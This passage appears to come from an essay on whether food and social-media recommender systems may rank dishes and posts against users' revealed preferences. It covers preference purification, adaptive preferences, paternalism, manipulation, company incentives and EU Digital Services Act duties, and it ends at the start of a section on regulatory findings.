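The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate what users prefer and recommend matching items, which makes users better off. This justification addresses neither gap. Khosrowi and Beck call it "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that most research on recommenders refers vaguely to economic theories that later work in behavioural science and philosophy has contradicted.

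Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, write that the traditional aim of finding the best items for a user is close to the theory of revealed preference. Said, Pera and Ekstrand, in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, criticise recommender research for treating behaviour as truth and preferences as stable. They add that researchers usually test whether a system can find the items users found in the past, which can't show whether it would have found those users something better.

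A company could avoid the criticism by saying only that its recommender helps people find dishes they are likely to order, and making no claim about their welfare. But then it could no longer answer complaints about harm by saying that it gives people what they want.

### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists think they can infer a person's welfare from her choices if they correct for mistakes. They try to work out what she would have chosen without those mistakes, a method that Hausman calls preference purification. In the version popularised by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a mistake is a decision that she would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The purified preferences are supposed to reflect her own judgement of what is good for her.

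The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method, which Infante and colleagues also describe. It separates the things a person chooses between, such as dishes, from the conditions under which she chooses, such as a dish's position on the screen. If she picks the same dish under all conditions, that dish counts as her preference. If her choices vary, the analyst discards those made when something impaired her ability to take in information or do what she intended. If the remaining choices still conflict, the analyst doesn't rank the dishes.

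Suppose the woman picks the salad whenever she orders before six and the burger whenever she orders after eight. If the app discards the late orders because she was tired, the remaining orders show a preference for the salad. If it keeps them, her orders don't show which she prefers. So the result depends on whether being tired and hungry counts as an impairment.

An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen shows how hard it is to identify a person's true preference. They offered workers a free snack, to be delivered a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, over something healthy, such as an apple. Infante and colleagues agree that the time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason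 to want a different snack next week. But the inconsistency doesn't show which choice was the mistake.

### The missing inner chooser

Infante and colleagues argue that purifying preferences treats each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Economists who use this method don't literally believe that, but it works only if people could form the same judgement in every context once error is removed.

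To test the idea, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every fact in every database. Otherwise he is like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to choose cream cake when a cafeteria displays it prominently. They ask whether the cake's position would also affect SuperReasoner's choice, and it is hard to see why it wouldn't. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his arteries and could easily resist it, but neither his knowledge nor his self-control settles how much the pleasure is worth to him.

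Suppose the woman's burger scores 9 for pleasure and 2 for health, and her salad scores 5 and 8. If *a* is the share of her attention that goes to pleasure, the burger is worth 2 + 7*a* to her and the salad 8 − 3*a*, so she prefers the burger when *a* is above 0.6. On Friday evening, looking at a photograph of the burger, *a* may be 0.7, and she chooses the burger. In front of the mirror on Saturday, it may be 0.4, and she chooses the salad. Her scores and arithmetic are correct both times, so purification can identify her true preference only if one value of *a* is the right one.

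In their reply to Hausman, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues object that psychology doesn't supply that value. Attention explains the choice in each setting, and calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. They also object that economists who define error as a departure from correct reasoning never describe the correct reasoning. They argue that sound reasoning may not always produce a single ranking, in which case a choice that varies with context needn't be an error.

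The same difficulty affects models that divide a user into an impulsive and a reflective self. The modeller decides that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, but the data on the user's choices don't confirm this.

### How far the repair can go

Hausman replies that no inner chooser is necessary. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, those facts are enough to show that he would be better off with the fruit.

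Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a place for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which mood represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on his mood when asked.

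Defenders of purification can also drop the idea of a correct reasoning process and require only that a person's attitudes be consistent. Suppose the woman intends to lose weight, believes this requires eating at most two burgers a week, and plans to eat four. We don't need a theory of an inner chooser to see that at least one of these attitudes has to change. But consistency alone doesn't determine which, because she could plan to eat two fewer burgers, give up the goal, or learn that exercise would make up for the extra two.

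Purification does work when what counts as a mistake doesn't depend on the person's mood. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for exactly the same electricity has made a mistake. A dinner app could likewise correct a customer who is about to pay $14 for a burger the same restaurant sells for $11 under another listing, or who hasn't noticed that a sauce contains nuts he is allergic to.

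An audit of Facebook suggests that the repair can sometimes go further. According to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, Facebook's main feed ranked white American users' Black friends systematically lower than their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users, even after allowing for users' interest in what their friends posted. When researchers asked these users which posts they wanted to see, they valued both groups' posts about equally, though some may have given the answer that sounded better. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the same pattern, and in a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These last two findings are evidence that quick choices contribute to the gap between the feed's ranking and what users say they want.

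The critique by Infante and colleagues therefore gives strong reason to doubt that everyone has a true preference about everything. It gives less reason to doubt that a particular person has one on a particular subject, if her judgement is the same whenever and however she is asked. Infante and colleagues claim only that there is no *general* reason to expect such preferences.

The Friday burger can fall on either side of this line. It is reasonable to call it a lapse if it is the woman's fourth that week, she had planned to stop at two, and she regrets it on Saturday morning, on Sunday evening and when she is next hungry. It is part of the life she wants if she planned it on Monday and is glad of it afterwards in every mood. But she might look forward to it all week, enjoy it, regret it in front of the mirror, and still have felt cheated if the app had hidden it. In that case, there may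 be no fact about her true preference for the app to discover.

The woman may have no single number for the app to estimate, which is different from the app being unsure what the number is. Each simulated traveller in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* had a definite welfare function, so a right answer existed even when the recommender held back because it was unsure.

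### Tastes formed by scarcity or habit

A stable preference can also be doubted because past deprivation may have shaped it. For example, a man might have grown up in a family that could rarely afford fresh vegetables. He can afford them now, but he orders instant noodles most evenings, gives them five stars and is still glad of his choice the next morning. He is well informed and has no trouble controlling himself, so purification would not change his preference.

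Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a taste that someone has fitted to limited options. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, point out that surveys can miss such adaptation. Someone who has got used to low vision or poor internet access may report the same well-being online as someone without these disadvantages. A platform that relied on such reports would see no reason to improve anything for her.

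A taste that began in scarcity can still be a true preference. Many people love the bean stews their grandparents ate because they couldn't afford meat. How the taste began matters less than whether the person has had a real chance to want something else. The app could offer the man a few vegetable dishes at the price of his noodles for a month. If he tried them and went back to noodles, there would be less reason to think he was just making do.

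By contrast, a customer who orders noodles because they are all she can afford this month hasn't adapted her preference. She may want something better and say so. A recommender that learns only from orders will treat noodles as her taste and keep showing them to her.

Habits are less troubling, and many are useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite research that explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning when time is short. If the woman has had a burger every Friday for ten years, she may have made a sensible decision once so that she didn't have to reconsider it every week. The habit is doubtful evidence of what she wants if her circumstances have changed, for instance because her doctor has found high cholesterol, and she hasn't reconsidered the habit since.

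### Tastes that the recommender produced

A month of vegetable dishes could itself change what the man likes. Simulations have shown how a recommender could shift its users' tastes, but they can't show whether a shift is an improvement.

Suppose the app shows the woman burgers until salads bore her, or lentils until she loves them, and she is equally content with the change in either case. Her approval afterward can't distinguish a good change from a bad one. She would have objected to the burgers beforehand, but letting people's earlier preferences veto changes would also rule out many that they are glad of. Asking other customers who have been through the same change doesn't settle it either, because their tastes have changed too.

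The disagreement disappears if she asked for the change and is still glad of it later. If she didn't ask for it, her earlier and later selves each judge by their own tastes, and neither has an obvious claim to decide for the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among the problems for any attempt to align an AI system with a person's preferences, because it is unclear what alignment means once those preferences change.

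Brown suggests considering instead how a change came about. He describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The recommendations prompted her to ask a question about herself, which she answered without treating them as proof.

Brown contrasts her with an imaginary woman, Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim. When Farah's feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she must be behaving like one and distances herself from her conservative relatives. In fact the system chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. Farah may be happy with the result, but she has changed her life because of a false belief about herself. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain why people see what they see.

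This test suits identities and opinions better than food, because a person can examine her reasons for calling herself progressive, but people mostly come to like lentils by eating them. An app could still tell the woman that it has been showing her more lentils and why, so she could stop it.

### Standards other than preference

If preferences are sometimes unstable, adapted or manufactured, a designer could judge recommendations by something other than preferences. The table compares what a dinner app should do about the woman's burger and the man's noodles under several standards.

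| Standard | What counts | The woman's Friday burger | The man's instant noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | What people order | Show it | Show them |
| Purified preference | What people would choose without mistakes | Show it unless it is clearly a lapse | Show them |
| Experienced well-being | How people feel during and after the meal | Show it if the pleasure outweighs the regret | Show them |
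| Objective goods | A list such as health, pleasure and friendship | Probably show it less often | Show vegetables more often |
| Capabilities | Which meals people are really able to choose | Keep burger and salad equally easy to find | Add vegetable dishes he can afford |
| Role-based standards | What people may expect of a dinner app | Follow the limits she has set | Show them, along with other dishes at that price |

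Experienced well-being seems easier to measure than a true preference because the app can ask people how they feel, but their answers also depend on context. Infante and colleagues cite research in which people judging their lives as a whole give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. The woman may report a worse mood if the app has just asked about her weight. This standard also doesn't help the man, because he is happy with his noodles.

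A list of objective goods handles his case best, since health can count as good for him whether or not he cares about it. It works worst for the retired cook for the same reason, because a list that weights health heavily would push the burgers he has knowingly chosen down his screen. A list that gives more weight to pleasure and autonomy might leave them at the top. Someone has to set those weights, as with re-ranking by a health score.

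Sgarro and Ramachandran favour Sen's own alternative, which evaluates what people are able to do and be. Under this approach, people examine their values instead of having their preferences taken as given, and the options open to a person count even if they don't choose them. For the dinner app, this would mean giving customers more real choice, for example by including cheap vegetable dishes and letting them switch off personalised ranking. But the app must still put one dish first, and the approach doesn't determine which. Sgarro and Ramachandran also think it fits public spaces such as social media best, so it suits a commercial delivery app less well.

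Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to stop using preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrow task would follow criteria for that task.

A good waiter tells guests what is in a dish, remembers that one of them is avoiding salt, and stops refilling the bread basket when she asks. He can do this without knowing what she truly wants from life. An app held to the same standard would keep to a limit of two burgers a week if the woman had set one, and would otherwise bring her the burger.

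But a dietitian would ask about the burger, and a dinner app could act as either a waiter or a dietitian. The parties involved have to agree on its role, and they want different things. Milano and colleagues identify four groups with a stake in any recommender: its users, the providers of the items, the platform and society. A dinner app's providers include restaurants that make their money from burgers, and they would have a say in how often the app reminds a customer that she meant to eat fewer burgers.

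## Arguments for and against overriding users

The dinner app has to put some dish at the top of the woman's screen tonight, whether or not anyone can say what she truly wants. People who would move the salad up can therefore argue as follows:

1. Every ranking steers people towards some dishes and away from others.
2. The present ranking steers them by an objective they did not choose.
3. It leaves some of them worse off by their own standard.
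4. So changing it wrongs nobody.

Opponents reply that competent adults may choose what is bad for them, and that designers don't know what is good for a particular person. They add that a ranking influences people without their noticing, and that a company with permission to correct its customers will use that permission for its own benefit. They usually call such corrections paternalism, a term that covers several different things.

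### Kinds of paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, a company acts paternalistically towards a customer if it interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because it believes this will be good for her. By this definition, moving the burger down isn't paternalistic if the woman has asked the app to do it. Putting burgers first to sell more of them isn't paternalistic either, however bad it is for her.

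Weak paternalists interfere only with the means people choose to reach their goals. They would correct a customer who wants to lose weight and wrongly believes that a 1,200-kilocalorie salad is a light meal. Strong paternalists also interfere with the goals themselves, so they might decide that a retired cook cares too little about living longer.

Paternalists also disagree about whether to override informed, voluntary choices. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. Likewise, a soft paternalist would show the cook a single notice about the salt in his burger and then let him eat it. A hard paternalist might keep the burger from him even after he had read the notice.

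### Whether a ranking can be neutral

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards their own good while leaving every option open. They point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. If it puts fruit there instead of cake, customers can still buy the cake at the same price.

One objection is that having an effect differs from trying to have one. An alphabetical list of restaurants favours Aladdin's Kebabs over Zorba's Salads, but nobody is trying to change what people eat. However, once the designers know that the order increases kebab sales, they need a reason to keep it. They may have a good one, such as helping customers find names faster. They can't justify the order just by saying they left it alone, because that is also a decision about what people will see first.

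So no ranking is neutral in its effects, but this supports correction less than its defenders might hope. The app has to put some dish first, but it can avoid messaging the woman at nine in the evening or choosing the photo most likely to tempt her. If she sorts the list by price, the ranking still steers her, but by a standard she picked.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, argue that people can be autonomous without being free of outside influence, since circumstances and other people always shape choices. If that's right, the app's present ranking doesn't wrong the woman merely by influencing her, so a complaint about the ranking has to be about where it steers her or how.

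### An objective that users did not choose

The woman uses the app voluntarily, and her own orders largely determine what she sees. She didn't choose the app's objective, but restaurant guests don't choose the owner's objective either, and few of them feel wronged.

But the company decided what her orders would count towards, and Bonicalzi and colleagues say that most recommenders serve other parties' interests, such as higher sales. In the newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias contrasts a video feed with a high-school teacher who recommended a three-volume history of government to him. The teacher knew which books he had enjoyed and thought this one would help him become a better version of himself. A feed that maximises viewing time does not choose videos for that purpose, even if the company says it shows people what interests them.

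Using an app can't be consent to an objective the user doesn't know about. Karpati, Najjar and Ambrossio (2020), in *Ethics of Food Recommender Applications*, argue that informed consent includes knowing how the provider makes its money. They also distinguish ordinary recommenders, which are offered as a way for people to find whatever they like, from the many food apps that offer their designers' values, such as health, to users who share them. Someone who installs an app that scores groceries for health has agreed to some steering towards health, unlike a customer of a delivery app.

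Designers who add a health weight of 0.3 to correct the ranking would impose another objective that the woman did not choose. If imposed objectives are the problem, the remedy is to let her choose one.

### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) explains this test with three kinds of case.

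A nudge can leave people better off by their own judgment. This can happen when they already know what they want. Meredith, for example, has a mild weight problem and no serious trouble with self-control. When restaurants start printing calorie labels, she sometimes picks a lighter dish, loses weight and is glad of the labels. Nudges can also help people who struggle with self-control. A student who drinks more than she would like hears that four out of five students drink only twice a month or less, and she cuts back and is glad.

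In the remaining cases, the nudge itself produces the preference. Gretchen knowingly eats high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria and likes them a lot. When the employer moves the salads and fruit to the most visible spot, she eats those instead and likes them a lot too. Both cafeterias pass the test. Sunstein accepts this, and points out that a salad she disliked would still fail. To decide between the cafeterias, he would ask directly about people's welfare or look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

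The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, replies that people's judgements may keep changing after the nudge. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor emphasised what he would lose without it. Sugden adds that, just before the operation, Thomas might read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. The test then has the same problem as purified preferences, because somebody has to decide which of his judgements counts.

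Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how common self-control problems are. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said yes. Sugden objects that the question covered every area of life and any issue, however small, and that it began by saying many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count the people who use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that locks gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week.

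That is 0.1% of users a week, or at most 6% a year if nobody locked an account twice. Sunstein's figure is probably too high as an estimate of serious problems, for the reasons Sugden gives. The button figure is probably too low, because people who underestimate their problem won't press it. Some users are therefore worse off by their own standard, but this doesn't justify a ranking that treats every user as if they were.

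The two also disagree about the word "paternalism". Sunstein accepts it, and says even a satnav is paternalistic, because it is supposed to be better than the driver at finding the way to the destination he entered. Sugden answers that the driver has hired an expert, and that if this is paternalism, so is employing a gardener, and the word loses any useful meaning. Sugden's usage fits the consent condition better. By that usage, the woman who sets a weight goal may be hiring the app, but only to do what she asked. She might have wanted an occasional suggestion rather than an app that puts burgers at the bottom of every list.

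### Whether changing the ranking wrongs anyone

Suppose 40 in 100 customers of a food-ordering app wish they ordered fewer burgers, and the other 60 are happy as they are. A healthier ranking for everyone helps the 40 but makes it harder for the 60 to find what they want. Defenders of the change can answer that none of the 60 had a right to the old ranking. This seems correct for the home screen, which the company changes all the time. A customer who hasn't asked for anything can't complain that the first dish isn't her favourite.

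If a customer types "burger" and the app shows her salads first, it treats her request as a mistake, even if she finds the burgers on the second page. She could fairly object that the app disregarded what she asked for, even if the extra step took her two seconds and she ended up healthier.

People other than customers might also have a complaint. Milano, Floridi and Taddeo (2020), in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges*, found that user-centred work neglects everyone else with a stake in a recommender. They separate losses of utility from violations of rights, as Karpati and colleagues explain, and count both unfair recommendations and encroachments on autonomy as violations. A burger restaurant has no right to the top position, but it can reasonably object if it loses half its orders because of a health score that nobody will explain.

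The argument for correction therefore supports only part of its conclusion. The company may change its unsolicited suggestions for customers who want that, if it does so openly and by a defensible standard, but overriding a request needs further justification.

### The right to choose badly

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant" for interfering with his liberty. He applied this rule to people of full age and ordinary understanding. He wanted people to do much more to promote one another's good, but without compulsion by law or by the pressure of public opinion.

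Listing a salad first is neither of these, so Mill's rule doesn't forbid it. But his reason for the rule also applies to cases the rule allows. He thought a man's own way of arranging his life was best because it was his own. If the cook's dinners follow somebody else's plan for his health, they are less his own, even if he can still order any burger. The same is true if they follow somebody else's plan for his money, so this reason counts against the present ranking too.

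Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, distinguishes the objection that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the objection that it violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. Experiments on nudges can address only the first objection. Even proof that a healthier ranking would add two years to a user's life would not answer the user's claim to a right to decide.

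The philosopher Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), thinks people's claim to make their own choices is worth much less than most believe. She starts with a man about to drink antifreeze that he mistakes for a sports drink. If he won't listen, a decent bystander will grab his arm. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like this, because people make errors in reasoning that information doesn't correct. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats and require restaurants to serve smaller portions. She calls nudges "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people and still leave them free to ruin their health. In her view, paternalism is justified whenever its benefits outweigh its harms, including the psychological burden on the people it restricts.

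A review of Conly's book, *Against autonomy* (2014), describes her position as paternalism about means only, in which the government helps people achieve goals they have set for themselves. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on libertarianism.org, objects that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously, not just caring about their welfare.

Even if Conly is right about the law, her argument doesn't apply to a dinner app. She defends laws that an elected government passes to prevent serious harm from errors. One burger is not a serious harm, the cook has made no error, and the company is not elected. A ban by a single app also wouldn't work, because the cook could order from another one. It would limit his choice on that app without improving his diet, so it would fail Conly's own test, which requires a ban to do more good than harm.

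### What designers can't know

*Nudge and Democracy* (2011), on the political blog Crooked Timber, argues that experts have no special knowledge of what ordinary people want. It adds that Thaler and Sunstein give people no way to comment on or correct the experts' plans, so the experts have no systematic way to discover their own mistakes.

Yuka, a French app that scores groceries for millions of users, shows how such mistakes can arise. When Karpati and colleagues examined it, 60% of a product's score came from its Nutri-Score, 30% from its additives and 10% from whether it was organic. Scientists still dispute the health benefits of organic food, and EU regulators don't consider many of the penalised additives harmful. If a biscuit earned 45 points out of 100 for nutrition and additives, an organic version would get 55. Yuka recommended alternatives only for products scoring below 50, so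 it would recommend one for the ordinary biscuit but not for the organic version. Karpati and colleagues worry most that manufacturers will redesign their food to suit such a score, which would spread its errors to people who have never used the app.

A dinner app is in a better position than a ministry to notice its mistakes. It can ask customers the next morning whether they were glad of a meal, and count how many switch a correction off. It also needs less knowledge when mistakes are cheap. Suppose a correction gains a customer *b* if it suits her and costs her *c* if it doesn't. On average, it does more good than harm if the share of customers it suits is greater than

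*c* / (*b* + *c*).

If moving the salad up gains 1 unit for each customer it suits and loses 0.1 units in scrolling for each of the others, it does more good than harm when it suits more than about 9% of customers. If removing the burger also gains 1 unit for each customer it suits but loses 2 for each of the others, it has to suit more than about 67%. So the objection from ignorance is much stronger against removing dishes than against reordering them. However, this calculation leaves out rights and assumes that a mistake harms every customer about equally.

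*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct their preferences when they choose, and defends another standard for judging whether they choose badly. But even a better standard would help designers only so much, because they would have to apply it to a person when they can see what that person eats for dinner but little else about their life.

### Influence that people don't notice

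Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Personalisation makes such influence harder to detect. Everyone in a cafeteria queue can see that the fruit is at eye level and can argue about it, but someone ordering food through an app sees only their own screen, which changes after every order, so they have nothing to compare it with. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls nudges that adapt to each person in this way "hypernudges".

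Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish between governing oneself and having the right to be treated as someone who can. A phishing email that fools nobody leaves its readers in control of their decisions, but it still violates that right. By the same reasoning, an app wrongs the woman if it learns when she is weakest and sends her pictures of food at those moments, even if she ignores the pictures, and whether they show burgers or salads.

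In *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein replies that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and that many of them, such as calorie labels and warnings, make people better at choosing. This answers the charge of coercion well but the charge of manipulation less well, because the freedom to resist an influence is of little use to someone who hasn't noticed it.

A better defense of correction is that it needn't be hidden. The app could write "Lighter dishes first, because of the goal you set in January" above the list, with a link to change it. If a correction would stop working once customers knew about it, the company shouldn't use it. A notice doesn't remove the influence entirely, since a good photograph still tempts people who know why it is there. But it gives the woman a chance to object, which she didn't have when the correction was hidden.

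### A company's own interests

Suppose the app earns $3 on a burger and $5 on a sponsored grain bowl. If it may override customers' choices for their health, its operator has a financial reason to classify grain bowls as healthy. Karpati and colleagues expect a similar problem in apps that promote an ethical aim, because a catchy word such as "healthy" attracts more users than a careful definition. The "healthy" category on the Australian platform consisted mostly of less healthy outlets, which suggests the worry is realistic.

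Allowing corrections gives the company no new power, since it already controls the ranking, but it does give the company a new excuse. Customers find it harder to argue with a change when the company says it is for their health than when it says it is for profit.

The excuse would be less useful if others could check it. Karpati and colleagues propose that a food app which calls a product healthy should tell users:

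- what criteria the product has to meet,
- who says that these are the right criteria,
- why anyone should trust those people,
- what other aims affect the recommendations, and
- how the app trades those aims off against health.

They also want independent experts and representatives of the public to take part, since a company on its own would be tempted to make the explanations as hard to find as possible. Another useful check is whether a company keeps a correction that costs it money, as Facebook only partly did with its "bad for the world" model. One reader of Slow Boring preferred clear laws to appeals to a company's conscience. He doubted that such appeals would achieve much, because competitors who ignore them gain an advantage and people easily convince themselves that what they do is right.

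### Six customers

The woman with the weight goal is the easiest of the six customers to help. Nobody in this debate objects to an app that suggests more salads at her request. Mill would not object either, and the app passes Sunstein's test as long as she remains glad of the help. The designers only have to avoid doing more than she asked.

The second customer has set no goal and never commented on his meals. Like Gretchen, he may be content with whichever he is shown, burgers or salads. In that case Sunstein's test doesn't favor either. The app could show him some of each, which would also reveal more about his tastes than another month of burgers. There is no evidence that he wants to eat less fat, so steering him toward salads can't be justified as following his wishes. If he asks for burgers, as the retired cook might, only a strong paternalist still has a reason to overrule him.

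The third has diabetes. Her food choices matter more to her health, which seems to strengthen the case for correcting them, but a general health score could harm her. Plain white rice gets the best possible FSA score because the score ignores starch, which raises blood sugar. And if her blood sugar falls too low after a dose of insulin, she needs something sugary at once, which a healthier ranking would put near the bottom. She probably knows far more about managing her condition than the designers do. The app can help by listing the carbohydrates in each portion and letting her set her own limits. It should not guess her diagnosis from her orders and change her recommendations without telling her.

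The fourth customer once had an eating disorder, so advice about calories is itself dangerous for her. She can't ignore a number once she has seen it, although labels are usually considered the gentlest kind of correction because people can ignore them. The same label that pleases Meredith may make this customer ill again. An average across customers doesn't show this difference. If calorie labels benefit 95 customers by 1 unit each and harm 5 by 30 units each, the total is 95 − 150 = −55. If the app shows the numbers only to those who ask, and 40 of the 95 ask but none of the 5, the total is +40.

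Some users with an eating disorder will ask a dinner app to help them lose weight. That wish can be part of the illness, so following it could be the worst thing the app can do. Ryan (2022) notes that a significant proportion of dietary apps are built for dieting and weight loss, so many would accept the goal without question. A soft paternalist could justify stepping in because the user's choice may not be fully voluntary. A dinner app can't diagnose its users, but it can refuse dangerously low calorie targets from everyone, which affects other customers little and doesn't require it to find out who is ill.

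The fifth is an eleven-year-old who orders on her father's phone. Mill's rule against interference doesn't cover her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that opponents of paternalism bear the burden of proof when children are involved. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, argues that recommenders are especially risky for children because their impulse control is still developing. But her father has a much better claim than the company to decide what she eats, so the app should give him the controls. Whatever he sets, the app shouldn't use her weak impulse control to sell her more. In practice, they share one account, so the app can't easily tell which of them is ordering.

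Suppose a user of a food delivery app wants to eat better but has $8 for dinner, and the salad costs $14. She isn't making a mistake that a paternalist could correct. Moving the salad to the top of the list would only show her something she can't afford. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a nudge doesn't significantly change people's economic incentives, so it can't make the salad affordable. Removing the cheap burger would be worse, since she might go without dinner. The app could rank the dishes within her budget by how healthy they are, or the company could charge less to deliver them. If no healthy dish is within her budget, changing the ranking won't help her eat better.

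### Courses between leaving users alone and overriding them

Several compromises avoid the choice between showing everyone what they are most likely to order and correcting them against their will. The table shows how each one handles the two forms of the dilemma.

| Compromise | Her orders conflict with a goal she has set | Her orders, ratings and requests all favour burgers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | Resolves it if she gives the same answer on different days | Leaves it, because she has already answered |
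| A default she can switch off | Resolves it if the default follows her goal | Partly resolves it, though she has to undo a decision made for her |
| A commitment she sets in advance | Resolves it best, until she wants to break the commitment | Leaves it, because she has no reason to set one |
| Disclosure | Leaves it, but she can correct a misunderstanding | Leaves it, but she knows what to object to |
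| Declining to recommend | Leaves it, because habit will probably decide | Resolves it, because she can search for her burger |

Asking is the most respectful of these, but a question can push people towards an answer, as in Sunstein's survey. "Do you want to lose weight?" is a bad question to ask every new customer, because some have had an eating disorder. "Should we consider anything besides taste?" is better, with choices such as a lower price, less salt, more vegetables or nothing else. It would also help the woman with $8.

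A default is useful for people who never state a preference, but the company may wrongly treat their silence as agreement. Most people, like the users of Meta's hidden like counts, seem to keep whatever setting they are given. An off switch makes a default easier to justify only if customers can find it, so it should be next to the recommendations rather than deep in the menus. Once a customer turns the healthier ranking off, it should stay off, because an app that turns it back on after every update is still overriding that customer's choice.

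Letting users set limits in advance suits people whose wishes change with the time of day. Suppose that on Monday a woman sets a limit of two burgers a week on a food delivery app, and on Friday at eight she wants a third. If she can cancel the limit with one tap, it is only a reminder, but if she can't cancel it at all, her Monday decision overrides her Friday wish, and it isn't obvious that the Monday decision is better. A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel on Friday with effect from Saturday, so that she can drop the plan after a lasting change of mind but not on one tired evening. Restricting someone briefly at her own request can serve her autonomy in the long run. The limit applies only on this app, however, and she may be able to buy a burger nearby.

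Disclosure answers the objection about hidden influence and makes the company's motives easier to check, but it doesn't show that a correction is justified. A cook who is told that the company hid burgers because it thinks they eat too many would still be right to complain.

If the app declines to recommend anything, it can open to a search box or a plain list sorted by distance. This isn't neutral either, since people who have to think of a dish themselves will often think of their usual one. It would do little for the woman trying to change her habits, and in the simulation of travellers, a recommender that held back too often left people worse off. It works better for the cook, because designers who don't want to promote burgers to a man with high cholesterol can stop suggesting them and still let him search for one.

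## What the law asks of recommenders

So far, companies have decided whether to override what users want. Lawmakers have begun to limit that choice, mostly on social media. Some of the new rules require companies to inform users or offer them a choice, while others set a default or ban a practice. The European Union has some laws in force and two large proposals that could still change.

### Duties already in force

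The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It covers online platforms, including social networks and marketplaces, and exempts the smallest companies from many of its duties. *Digital Regulation*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that Article 27 concerns transparency about recommenders. A platform must state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its ranking and why, and how users can change them. The dinner app would have to tell the woman that her past orders largely determine what she sees, but it could still show her burgers every evening.

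Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests or behaviour from her personal data. Such a feed might show the newest posts or the ones most popular with everybody, but it won't necessarily be better for users. On Allrecipes, the method that recommended the same popular recipes to everyone still picked less healthy recipes than the ones users had rated.

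Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The standard is health, so a platform can be in breach even if its users have no complaints. The company chooses the measures at first, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can reject them as inadequate and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

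Article 28 requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In July 2025, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes them as covering everything from private accounts to changes in recommender systems. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the guidelines were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit ones, which users give through settings, feedback and surveys. They encourage platforms to prioritize explicit signals.

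KGI would also like the guidelines to name an objective, "long-term user value", which it defines by users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences. These are close to considered preferences, and a regulator would find them as hard to identify as a designer would, and much harder than checking whether a button works. The European Parliament has pointed out that the guidelines are not legally binding.

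### Three findings about design

The Commission has issued preliminary findings against both TikTok and Meta under the duty to reduce risks. Each company can examine the evidence and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion before the Commission decides whether there was a breach. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and took almost two years to publish its first preliminary finding on the app's addictive design.

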